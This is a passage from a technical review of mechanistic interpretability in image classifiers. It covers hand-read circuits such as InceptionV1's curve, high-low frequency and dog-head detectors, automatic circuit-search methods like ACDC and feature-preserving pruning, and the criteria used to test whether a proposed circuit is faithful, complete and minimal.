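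In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah summarizes how earlier layers build up to the curve detectors, starting with Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle. The network combines these into detectors for rough lines, then for proper lines and early curves, and finally into the full curve detectors. At each step, the weights are positive along the tangent of the shape being detected.

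*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a similar circuit in a vision transformer, a network with a very different design. Line detectors combine into a curve detector, which combines with further line detectors to form a feature for the upper half of a curve. This single example only mildly supports the idea that the same circuits form everywhere, but the change of architecture makes it more interesting than another convolutional example would be.

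### A copy written by hand

Someone who understands a circuit should be able to rebuild it. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this for curve detection in *Curve Circuits*. One team member chose the weights of a new network without looking at the original's. Olah describes the result as hundreds of units over five layers, with a small Python program to fill in the weights. According to Shah, it had about 50,000 parameters.

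The team then showed drawn curves to both networks. The artificial units approximately matched the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations but, unlike the natural ones, were not robust to colours and textures. Neel Nanda writes in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* that the team also substituted the hand-coded units into the circuit and compared performance. He calls the curve work a gold standard for interpretability.

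The copy is unusually strong evidence, because it is hard to write a working program from a description that gets the essentials wrong. But InceptionV1 may also detect curves in other ways, since the copy omits whatever the description omits. The trouble with colours and textures hints at what may be missing. While studying the early layers, Cammarata found that shape units take input from increasingly sophisticated texture units, which a recipe of lines and curves doesn't cover.

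### Detail on one side, blur on the other

Anyone might have guessed that an image classifier would detect curves, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of units that the team had not expected. Fifteen units in mixed3a respond when one side of the patch has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth (low frequency). They respond to a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, but also to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so they don't respond only at the edges of objects.

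Each unit prefers a particular direction for the change from detail to smoothness, and a network could produce that preference in at least two ways. The inputs could already have a direction, or the weights could create one by how they arrange inputs that have none. The weights show that the second explanation is correct here. Most of the strong inputs to unit 110 fall into two groups, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones. One group excites the unit on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the opposite. Every detector in the family uses the same two groups, and only their arrangement changes.

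To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few components. With two components, the approximation has the form

$$W_{ij}(d)\approx h_i\,H_j(d)+l_i\,L_j(d),\qquad h_i\ge 0,\; l_i\ge 0$$

Here $h_i$ and $l_i$ give the share of input *i* in each component, and $H_j(d)$ and $L_j(d)$ show where in the patch each component excites or inhibits detector *j*. $H_j$ and $L_j$ were near opposites, with one positive where the other was negative. The team also drew single-frequency patterns at many angles. One component responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the angle had little effect on either.

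This neat pattern may partly reflect InceptionV1's architecture, which has a bottleneck at this point that forces the weights into a small number of components. But the team found similar pairs of components in AlexNet and other networks without that bottleneck, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation. Unit 181 in the earlier layer was an exception to the pattern. It detects a contrast between textures and has a direction of its own, so the team expected a positive stripe down the middle of its grid. Instead, it behaved like another fine-texture input, perhaps because it responds more strongly to fine patterns.

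The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Eight of the twenty units in mixed3b with the largest total weights from the family help detect boundaries. A vertical boundary detector is strongly excited by units that detect a change in detail across a vertical line, whichever side has more detail. Other units have negative weights from the same detectors, so they respond to unbroken surfaces.

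Boundary detectors also show how badly multiplied-out weights can mislead. Let P respond to fine texture on the left and Q to fine texture on the right. A fine-texture unit T then has these weights:

| Connection | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| T to P | +1 | −1 |
| T to Q | −1 | +1 |
| T to a boundary unit that adds P and Q, multiplied out | 0 | 0 |

Fine texture strongly affects the boundary unit, although the bottom row suggests that it has no effect. If fine texture appears only on the left, with an activity of 1, P receives 1 and Q receives −1. Q's ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the boundary unit gets 1. With fine texture on both sides, it gets 0. The effect of texture therefore depends on what is on the other side, and multiplying through the ReLU makes the two cases cancel. *Visualizing Weights* suggests computing the gradient on a particular image instead, or finding the largest gradient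 that any image can produce.

High-low frequency detectors occur between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet. Neuroscientists have since looked for comparable cells in mice.

### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit is deeper in the network and spans four layers. InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs, which is unsurprising because it has to tell so many breeds apart. Olah and colleagues were surprised by how it handles the direction a dog is facing. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which run side by side over three layers and inhibit each other at each step. Units after these pathways respond to a head facing either way. A crude detector, by contrast, could respond to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

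In simplified form, with *L* and *R* for the evidence of a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place, and *a* for the strength of the inhibition,

$$D=\max(0,\;L-aR)+\max(0,\;R-aL)$$

A clear head facing left (*L* = 4, *R* = 0) gives *D* = 4, and so does a clear head facing right. If *a* = 1, a jumble of parts that supplies 4 to both *L* and *R* gives *D* = 0, so the circuit behaves like the logical operation XOR, "one or the other but not both". With weaker inhibition, at *a* = 0.5, the jumble gives 4, the same as a clear head but less than the 8 that plain addition would give. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, which fits a behaviour between XOR and plain addition.

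The grids at the last step also make geometric sense. The regions in which left-facing and right-facing heads excite the final unit extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up in the same place whichever way the dog is looking.

The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for curves. More direct routes bypass the two pathways and also carry information about parts of heads to the later units, and the published account doesn't measure how much they contribute. Olah reported removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the result supports the account. Olah and colleagues planned a full article on the circuit with further editing tests, but the Distill thread ended without one.

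### Patterns that recur

Biologists who study networks of genes use the word "motif" for a pattern of connections that keeps turning up, and Olah and colleagues borrowed it for neural networks. The dog heads illustrate one motif, *union over cases*, in which a network detects several versions of a thing separately and then combines them. The other main one is *equivariance*, in which a change to the input has the same effect as swapping units within a family. If *g* rotates the image and *f* gives the activities of a family of curve detectors, then

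$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

On the right-hand side, *g* moves each activity to the unit for the rotated angle. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports such families for rotation, size and hue. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right pairs more common. Some cases are looser, such as units for dog heads with long and short snouts.

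The symmetry between units comes from a symmetry between weights. In an ideal case, for a rotation *T*,

$$W_{T(i)\,T(j)}(Td)=W_{ij}(d)$$

so if both units and the offset turn together, the weight stays the same. The saving is large. Ten early curve detectors and ten later ones have 100 grids between them, but if only the difference in angle matters, ten grids describe them all. Shah puts the overall reduction for the curve circuit at about fifty times.

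High-low frequency detectors have a preferred direction, although their inputs do not. Conversely, detectors of a change from green to purple, at various angles, combine into a unit for green surrounded by purple, which has no preferred direction. The weight pattern is the same in both cases, but with inputs and outputs exchanged. In the curve circuit, both layers have preferred directions, so the investigator must compare angles. Line detectors are a more complex case, because contrasts of any colour across the line excite them and contrasts along it inhibit them.

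Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also tested a prediction about InceptionV1's families of rotated features. They trained a network in which half the units had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. They didn't tune it and its accuracy was very low, but it learned counterparts of many of the families, including detectors of curves, boundaries and parting fur. This is decent evidence that the families are real, but weaker evidence about circuits, because they reported a match between features, not weights.

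Natural symmetry is only approximate. Families can have missing members, and one unit may be wired slightly differently from the rest, so anyone who extrapolates from a single member will miss these differences. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues picked the curve detectors in their illustration for clean weights and even spacing, so the typical case is messier than the diagrams. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) finds that a single group of directions in the same network covers every orientation continuously, without the gaps between the curve units. If so, the ten detectors are parts of one larger object, and dividing it into ten nodes in a circuit diagram is somewhat arbitrary, though the weights the diagram describes are the same.

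### How much of the network this covers

Olah estimates that about 3,000 of 10,000 units are well understood, but the share is much higher in the first five layers than in the rest. Counting 80 per cent of the 1,056 units in those layers as well understood gives about 850, which leaves roughly 2,150 among the other 9,000 or so, or about a quarter. The depth of study also varied, from a few minutes' look to whole articles. The two families that received their own articles, the curve and high-low frequency detectors, contain only 25 units between them. Olah's estimate covers only units whose meaning seems clear. Reading a circuit also requires understanding the connections between units, and there is no comparable figure for those.

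Circuits are easier to read in early layers. An account of a circuit is only as reliable as the labels on its inputs, and checking those labels requires tracing how the inputs are computed, back to the pixels. This takes a few steps near the start of the network but many further in, where clean units are also harder to find. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes the limited success of the early circuit work in later layers to the number of polysemantic units there. Even when a clean unit exists, the next layer may not preserve it. For example, InceptionV1 spreads the output of a car detector over units that mostly detect dogs.

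The ranking step has a weakness at every depth, because a unit has a long tail of small input weights as well as a few large ones. *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of a unit's behaviour the small weights explain. Suppose a unit has five inputs with a weight of 1 and 250 inputs with a weight of 0.05. The small weights make up only 11 per cent of the total squared weight, but if every input has an activity of 1, they contribute 12.5 to the unit and the large ones contribute 5. If the small weights had mixed signs, they would mostly cancel, but a ranking by size would be the same. The ranking also ignores how often an input is active, so a large weight from a unit that almost never responds may rank first. Networks trained to have few small weights might be easier to read, but findings from them may not apply to ordinary networks.

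Factorization avoids some of these difficulties by summarizing many weights at once, but its components can themselves be polysemantic. Applied to a boundary detector, for instance, the basic method puts both directions of frequency change into one component. Components also differ from unit to unit, which makes it hard to combine the separate accounts into one account of the network.

Reading circuits from the weights is also laborious. The team spent months on the curve family, which was a favourable case, with shallow circuits, strong symmetry and a shape that is easy to draw. Their hand-written copy has 50,000 parameters, less than 1 per cent of the 6.8 million in InceptionV1, which is itself small by current standards.

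## Searching for circuits automatically

An automatic search scores the parts of a network by how much a chosen behaviour depends on them and keeps the highest-scoring parts, so researchers do not have to judge which connections to follow. This takes minutes or hours instead of months, and it can cover every layer back to the pixels. The result is a list of units or connections, so someone still has to work out what they compute.

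Every search depends on four choices. The investigator first chooses a behaviour and a number that measures it on a chosen set of images, such as the network's score for "tow truck" or the response of one curve detector. The second choice is whether to search over whole units or the connections between them, each of which is a grid of weights in a convolutional network. Searching over units gives a shorter list, but if a unit serves two circuits, only a search over connections can keep some of its links and drop the rest. The third and fourth choices are how to score each part and what threshold to set for keeping it. The threshold largely determines the circuit's size, so two people with identical scores can report different circuits if they set different thresholds.

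### Patching one connection at a time

Automatic search grew out of work on language models, where researchers tested parts of a network by *activation patching*, which means copying a unit's activity from one run into another and measuring how the output changes. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate it in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* on a vision transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran the network on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and saved its activity, then ran it on the sound of rain with the output of one early module replaced by the saved value. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer from rain to vacuum cleaner.

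Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that researchers who found circuits by hand had all followed much the same routine. These researchers chose a behaviour, a dataset and a measure, decided how finely to divide the network, and then patched one part after another to see what they could remove. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). One of their test cases was GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which it continues with a number above 17. Each sentence has a corrupted version in which the starting year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit number is a valid continuation.

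ACDC works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole network as the candidate circuit, and save every activity on the corrupted inputs.
2. Take the part nearest the output. For one connection into it, replace what the connection carries with its value on the corrupted input.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from that of the full network. If the change is small, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
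4. Repeat for the other connections into that part, then move back to the next part, until the search reaches the input.

If *G* is the full network, *H* the current candidate and *e* the connection under test, ACDC removes *e* when

$$D(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and τ is the threshold. On the sentences about years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the known circuit. Conmy and colleagues point out that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard, since people may have included connections that don't matter and missed some that do.

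When either of two connections is enough to produce the output, testing them one at a time removes whichever is tested first. Suppose the output is max(A, B), where A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A changes nothing, because B is still 1, so ACDC removes A. Patching B then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps B. Testing B first would remove B instead. If the output were min(A, B), patching either one would lower it to 0, so ACDC would keep both. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order changed the result. Image networks have many families of similar units, so redundancy of this kind is probably common in them.

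ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the behaviour. If the measure is how much higher the model scores the right answer than wrong ones, removing such a component increases that margin, so the search discards it. With KL divergence as the measure, ACDC recovered these components only at very small thresholds. On two toy models whose true circuits were known, ACDC did badly when it replaced activities with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

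Subnetwork probing instead learns the whole selection at once. It gives every part a number between 0 and 1 and trains these numbers to keep the behaviour while pushing as many as possible to 0. ACDC beat an adapted version of subnetwork probing on three of the five known circuits. Conmy and colleagues also ran the searches on "reset" networks, which should have contained no such circuit. Subnetwork probing was somewhat more likely than ACDC to find one anyway.

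### The gradient shortcut

ACDC has to run the network again for every connection it tests. A faster method, *attribution patching*, estimates all the effects together. As Cirillo and colleagues describe it, the method needs one forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the output measure *M* with respect to every activity. The estimated effect of changing an activity from *a* to *a′* is

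$$\Delta M\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The estimate is the change in the activity *a* times the gradient of the output measure *M*. It would be exact if *M* changed linearly with *a*, but networks contain many ReLUs, which are not linear. Let *M* = ReLU(2*a* − 3), and let the patch raise *a* from 1 to 3. Before the patch, *M* is ReLU(−1) = 0, and afterwards it is ReLU(3) = 3, so the true change is 3. But at *a* = 1 the ReLU is off, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0. If the patch instead lowers *a* from 3 to 1, the gradient is 2 and the estimate is −2 × 2 = −4, although the true change is −3.

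A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between the two values of *a*. At *a* = 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, the gradients are 0, 2, 2 and 2. Their average is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change in *a* gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, which is the right answer. Each point requires another pass through the network.

Despite the approximation, attribution patching has become a standard tool. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites evidence that it can outperform ACDC at finding circuits, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) lists several refinements. For image networks, the example suggests that it is safer to start from images that contain the thing of interest, because a gradient computed on an image where a unit is switched off gives no information about what the unit would do if it switched on.

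### Why images are harder than text

Photographs have no obvious equivalent to changing only the relevant year in a sentence about a war. Setting a unit to zero avoids the need for a second image, but it may put the network in a state that no photograph produces. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) patched a circuit for cars in InceptionV1 with activities from a random photograph of a banana. This removes the evidence for a car but also changes the background and adds evidence for a banana, so the effect on the output combines all three changes.

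*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), a study of vision transformers, uses more closely matched pairs of images. They come from ForAug, a collection of ImageNet photographs in which one program has outlined and removed the object and an inpainting model has filled the hole with a plausible background. For example, a photograph of a zebra is paired with the same scene without the zebra. Because everything else stays in place, a difference between the model's runs on the two images should come from the object.

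Inpainting only the object also has a drawback, because a network may use the background to recognize the object. For example, a road may help it recognize tow trucks. The road remains in the image after the truck is removed, so patching a unit that responds to roads changes little, and the search leaves that unit out. The inpainted area may also contain traces of the inpainting model.

The other difficulty is that each unit produces values at many positions across the image. The 96 first-layer units in Zeiler and Fergus's network produce 290,400 values for each photograph. Searching over these separately would be slow and of little use, because a dog's snout is in a different place in every photograph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) deals with a similar problem in text by dividing sentences into spans with set roles, so that the same role lines up across examples of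 different lengths, but no comparable template fits a collection of dog photographs.

Searches on image networks therefore usually combine a connection's effects at all positions into one score, which depends on how they are combined. Suppose a connection raises the behaviour by 3 at one position and lowers it by 3 at another. A plain sum gives 0, as if the connection did nothing, while a sum of absolute values gives 6. With either method, the search keeps or drops the connection's whole grid of weights, so the investigator can still read the spatial pattern in any connection that is kept.

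### Pruning a network down to one feature

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, by Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), comes closest to automating the circuits team's work. Their method starts from one unit and removes as many of the connections leading to it as possible while preserving its response. Engineers who prune networks to make them smaller usually retrain between cuts, but Hamblin and colleagues did not, because they wanted a circuit that the network already contained.

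With thousands of connections, nobody can try every combination. The method therefore scores each connection on its own and keeps the best. Let $a_{ij}(p)$ be what the connection from unit *i* to unit *j* contributes at position *p*, and let *f* be the response to be preserved. The score that worked best, called ActGrad, is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left|a_{ij}(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}(p)}\right|$$

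where *P* is the set of positions. Each term is the gradient shortcut for setting the contribution to zero, with the sign dropped so that positions cannot cancel. Adding the scores over many images gives one number per connection.

Hamblin and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, and on a version of AlexNet trained to have fewer large weights. In each network they took 60 units, from the third convolutional layer to the last, and scored the connections using 2,000 photographs, two per category. They then kept between 99 and 0.1 per cent of the connections leading to each unit and compared its responses before and after pruning. ActGrad and two other gradient scores performed about equally well, and all three beat ranking by weight size. This fits the concern that a large weight from a rarely active unit can rank too high.

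Some units need far fewer connections than others. For each of 896 units in the specially trained AlexNet, half the connections were enough to keep the correlation with the original response above 0.99. With a fifth of the connections or less, some units lost their response while others barely changed. One unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 connections in the full network, but a circuit of 13 reproduced its responses closely. The diagram of those 13 connections goes back to the pixels. Its thickest lines show that the unit responds mainly to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the unit's feature visualization had suggested something much more complicated.

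These correlations somewhat overstate how well the circuits reproduce the original responses, because Hamblin and colleagues measured them on the same 2,000 photographs they used to choose the connections. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so a circuit that responds exactly half as strongly as the original still scores 1, even though a later layer would receive only half the signal.

The circuit the search finds depends on the images chosen, and Hamblin and colleagues used this to study a unit in AlexNet that detects concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations, then pruned the network to preserve the unit's response to just one arc. The resulting circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. When this circuit was compared with one for an arc at a different orientation, less than a tenth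 of their combined connections were in both. The unit therefore seems to combine separately computed arcs into a circle, much as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 combine pieces into a curve. Drawn corners lowered the unit's activity, through separate sets of connections for corners at different angles. The same approach can separate the unrelated triggers of a polysemantic unit.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extends this line of work to the output categories of a convolutional network.

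### Following the links between layers

Pruning needs a target unit, which an investigator may not have. Rajaram and colleagues start from a few example images of a concept, such as cars, and look for units that pass information about it from layer to layer. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, first scores every pair of units in neighbouring layers. For an earlier unit *m* with activity $a_m$ and a later unit *n* with activity $y_n$, the score is

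$$A_{mn}=\text{average over images of }\;|a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial\lVert y_n\rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

where $\lVert y_n\rVert$ is the overall size of *n*'s grid of activity. An earlier unit scores well if it is active on these images and the later unit is sensitive to it. The search then picks the *k* units in the first layer with the strongest links forward. In each following layer, it picks the *k* units with the strongest links to those already chosen. It sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers, choosing again each time, until the selection stops changing.

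On 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, with *k* = 5, the method recovered all four units of a car circuit that the Distill team had found in InceptionV1 by reading weights. It also found other units that respond to cars. Some of these may appear only because the search has to return five units per layer. Rajaram and colleagues call this fixed width the method's main limitation.

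Rajaram and colleagues also built a test in which the intermediate concepts were known. Each image in their CatFish dataset shows two objects side by side on a plain background, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas. InceptionV1 learned to identify which of 20 combinations of 10 objects an image shows. Disabling the circuit for one object should make the network confuse the combinations that differ only in that object. When they disabled the sports car circuit and showed a sports car with a loafer, the network spread its answer about evenly over all the combinations that include a loafer. The circuit therefore seems to carry information about the sports car and little else.

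On the same test, removing units chosen by the size of their weights had almost no effect, no more than removing random ones. Removing the most active units had a larger effect, but still less than removing the circuit. This is evidence against ranking units by weights alone, but weaker evidence against the circuits team's practice, which also relied on the units' labels. CatFish is also an easy case, because its objects don't overlap and never appear in a natural setting.

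The search can also help correct a model's errors. CLIP can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if the words "green traffic light" appear in the picture. Rajaram and colleagues used 50 images to find a circuit for the written words, then removed it by cutting 6 per cent of the connections in one layer. Accuracy on such misleading images rose from 3 to 87 per cent.

### Concepts instead of units

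All these searches return units, and polysemantic units are still hard to interpret. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use directions instead. For a category such as tow trucks, they take 50 photographs and divide each into regions that the layer under study represents in a similar way. They start with large regions in the last layer and divide them further in earlier ones. They then pass each region through the network with the rest of the image blanked out, and group the regions that produce similar activity. Each group is a "concept", and its average activity is a direction in that layer.

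To link a concept in an earlier layer to one in a later layer, the method takes the regions that belong to the later concept. For each region, it computes whether a small step at the earlier layer, in the direction of the earlier concept, would bring the later layer's activity closer to the later concept. The strength of the link is the share of regions for which it would. Random directions give about 0.5, and the method discards links that are not reliably different from that.

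In VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the resulting diagram shows a concept for a wheel on a road, built from concepts for wheels and asphalt. Across three networks, two of them convolutional, Kowal and colleagues found the most concepts, about 20 per category, roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the way through the network. By the last layer only about two remained, typically the object and its background. The diagrams can also help explain mistakes. When one network misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the image regions for the folding hood and background matched concepts from the rickshaw diagram, while those for the wheel and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle diagram.

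When Kowal and colleagues suppressed a concept in each layer, accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions, so the concepts contribute to the network's accuracy. The evidence for the links between concepts is weaker. A link's strength measures how often the effect is positive, not how large it is, so a tiny but consistently positive effect scores 1. Isolated regions on blank backgrounds are also unlike the images the network was trained on.

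Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, object that a diagram of directions makes it hard to say where in the network a concept is. They return to units, but produce several small circuits for one photograph instead of one large circuit for a category. The search starts from "root" units whose activity on the photograph is in the top 1 per cent for the whole dataset. It sets a root unit to zero and records which units in the next layer lose activity:

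$$S_{NS}(s\to t)=\frac{\max\big(0,\;y_t-y_t^{(s=0)}\big)}{\sum_{t'}\max\big(0,\;y_{t'}-y_{t'}^{(s=0)}\big)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the activity of a later unit *t*, and $y_t^{(s=0)}$ is its activity with the earlier unit *s* silenced. A link must also pass a test of meaning, which requires the two units to share an above-average proportion of the images that most excite them. Units that pass both tests join the circuit, and the search continues from them.

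For a photograph of a scoreboard, the search found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. Across 100 photographs, silencing all the circuits found for each photograph lowered ResNet50's average output score from 17.17 to 6.41. Silencing the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.66. Random units are an easy comparison, since most are probably not very active on any given photograph, while the search starts from the most active ones. Equally active units outside the circuits would have made a stricter test. Kwon and colleagues removed connections from the last block of ResNet50 in order of importance, and doing so damaged the network slightly faster when they used the ranking by Rajaram and colleagues than when they used their own.

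The test of meaning keeps a link when both units respond to the same images, so it also favours circuits in which, for example, an early unit for blue tones feeds a later one for blue patterns. When a later unit combines several different parts, few of the images that activate it most strongly may also strongly activate the unit for any single part. The search can therefore miss this kind of combination, which is what makes the curve and car circuits informative.

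In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) simplify the photograph before looking for the circuit. A small network learns to hide as many pixels as possible while keeping the classifier's answer and internal activity the same. The method then ranks units by their activity on the remaining pixels, and connections by weight times activity. For a photograph of a dog, ResNet-18 needed only about 5 per cent of the pixels, and its confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. That increase shows that the network processes the reduced image somewhat differently from the original, so the circuit may differ too. The paper presents its example circuits as diagrams and doesn't test the effect of removing a circuit.

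### Circuits that depend on the example images

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches for a "crocodile" circuit often give different results with different photographs of crocodiles, because they also pick up whatever the particular photographs have in common. To make the circuit depend less on the choice of photographs, the paper proposes a method that works with any search that returns units or connections. It deletes each example image with a probability of 60 per cent, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A unit enters the final circuit only if more than 95 per cent of the runs would select it.

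This voting comes with a guarantee. If *q* is the probability of deleting an image and τ the share of votes required, then no change to the examples of up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log q}\right\rfloor$$

images can alter any of the clear decisions, whether it adds, removes or replaces them. This holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. For *q* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is 1.17, so *r* = 1. The guarantee therefore covers only a single changed image at the settings used for most of the vision results. Larger sets of examples allow a stronger one.

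Anani and colleagues tested the method mainly on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, with circuits for 100 ImageNet categories. For "digital watch", the units kept by the voting responded to watch faces, while those left out mostly responded to hands and wrists. On ResNet-101, the best ordinary circuits used 70 per cent of the units and classified 83 per cent of the images correctly, while the best circuits from the voting used 34 per cent of the units and classified 95 per cent of the images correctly. Computation saved from one run can be reused in the others, so the 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one.

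Both kinds of circuit did better than the full network, which was right 78 per cent of the time. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network scored 7 per cent and the voted circuits 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the removal of misleading features. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own category, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the accuracy figures whether a circuit is better at detecting crocodiles or just biased towards that answer. This limitation doesn't affect the evidence that voting makes circuits smaller and more stable.

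### Comparing the searches

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | Clean and corrupted inputs, an output measure | One circuit of connections | At least one run of the network per connection |
| Feature-preserving pruning (Hamblin and colleagues) | One unit, and images (2,000 in the main test) | Connections from the pixels to that unit | One forward and one backward pass per image |
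| Cross-Layer Attribution (Rajaram and colleagues) | 25 to 100 images of a concept | The same number of units in every layer | Gradients for every pair of units in neighbouring layers |
| Visual Concept Connectome (Kowal and colleagues) | 50 images of a category | Directions and the links between them | 15 minutes for four layers, 36 hours for all |
| Granular Concept Circuits (Kwon and colleagues) | One photograph or several | Several small circuits of units | One rerun of the next layer per unit followed |
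| EXP-CAM (Suhail and colleagues) | One photograph | A mask and a diagram of active units | Seconds of training per photograph |
| Certified Circuits (Anani and colleagues) | Example images and any of several searches | Only the units or connections that most runs agree on | About 2.4 times the original search |

The methods also differ in how they treat inhibition, which is essential to both the curve and dog-head circuits. Kwon and colleagues set negative effects to zero, so their circuits contain only excitation. Rajaram and colleagues keep the sign of the gradient and choose the largest values, so inhibitory units rank last. Hamblin and colleagues drop the sign before ranking, and their method did find inhibition, in the circle detector's response to corners.

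Even a score that ignores the sign can miss inhibition if it has no effect on the images used. On a photograph of a dog that clearly faces left, the units for right-facing heads are inactive. Their activity times any gradient is zero, and setting them to zero changes nothing, so a search over such photographs would drop the inhibition between the left-facing and right-facing pathways. Someone reading the weights would see it at once. An automatic search would find it only if the investigator knew in advance to include images that excite both pathways, such as a jumble of dog parts.

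## Testing whether a proposed circuit is right

A search returns a circuit even if the network contains none worth finding, so the circuit needs to be tested on measures that the search did not optimize. Żukowska and colleagues, for example, prune connections using the score of the correct category, then judge the finished circuit by its accuracy. Most tests involve ablating either everything outside the circuit or something inside it, and comparing the result with the full network.

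### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The three standard criteria come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small selects one of two names to finish a sentence. Let *M* be the full network, *C* the circuit and *F* the average performance on the chosen behaviour. *F(C)* is the performance when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and the symbol \ means "without".

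- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone performs about as well as the network, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- *Completeness*: the two also stay close under damage. For every set *K* of units in the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
- *Minimality*: every unit *v* in the circuit matters in some situation. For each *v* there is a set *K* of other units in the circuit for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ is large.

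Suppose a network classifies photographs by whether they show a tow truck. Half the test photographs do, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. One group of units responds to the hook and crane, and another to the cab. A search returns a circuit made of the hook units and one further unit, U. The accuracies below are invented.

| Units left running | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 90% |
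| Proposed circuit | 88% |
| Whole network without the hook units | 87% |
| Proposed circuit without the hook units | 50% |
| Proposed circuit without U | 88% |

The circuit is faithful, because its accuracy is within 2 points of the network's. But it is incomplete, because it leaves out a second mechanism. Without the hook units, the circuit performs at chance, 37 points below the network, which still scores 87 per cent by using the cab. The circuit is also not minimal if removing U makes no difference, no matter which other parts are missing.

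Adding the cab units and dropping U would repair both faults. However, the cab units and the hook units would then each look unnecessary when tested alone, because either group can do the other's job. The definition of minimality therefore allows the tester to remove other units first. With the cab units gone, removing the hook units lowers accuracy from 88 to 50 per cent.

The GPT-2 circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance, and it seemed complete when the team removed random sets of components or whole groups with the same function. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets one component at a time, it found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 87 per cent of the model's original performance. Even a circuit of 20 units has more than a million sets, so nobody can check them all, and a claim of completeness depends on how thoroughly someone has looked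 for a counterexample.

Part of the trouble was that the model had backup components. When the team removed the components that copy the correct name, performance fell by only 5 per cent, because the backups took over. Ablating components one at a time is a poor way to find such backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), it scored between 0.60 and 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ablating components jointly scored at least 0.94.

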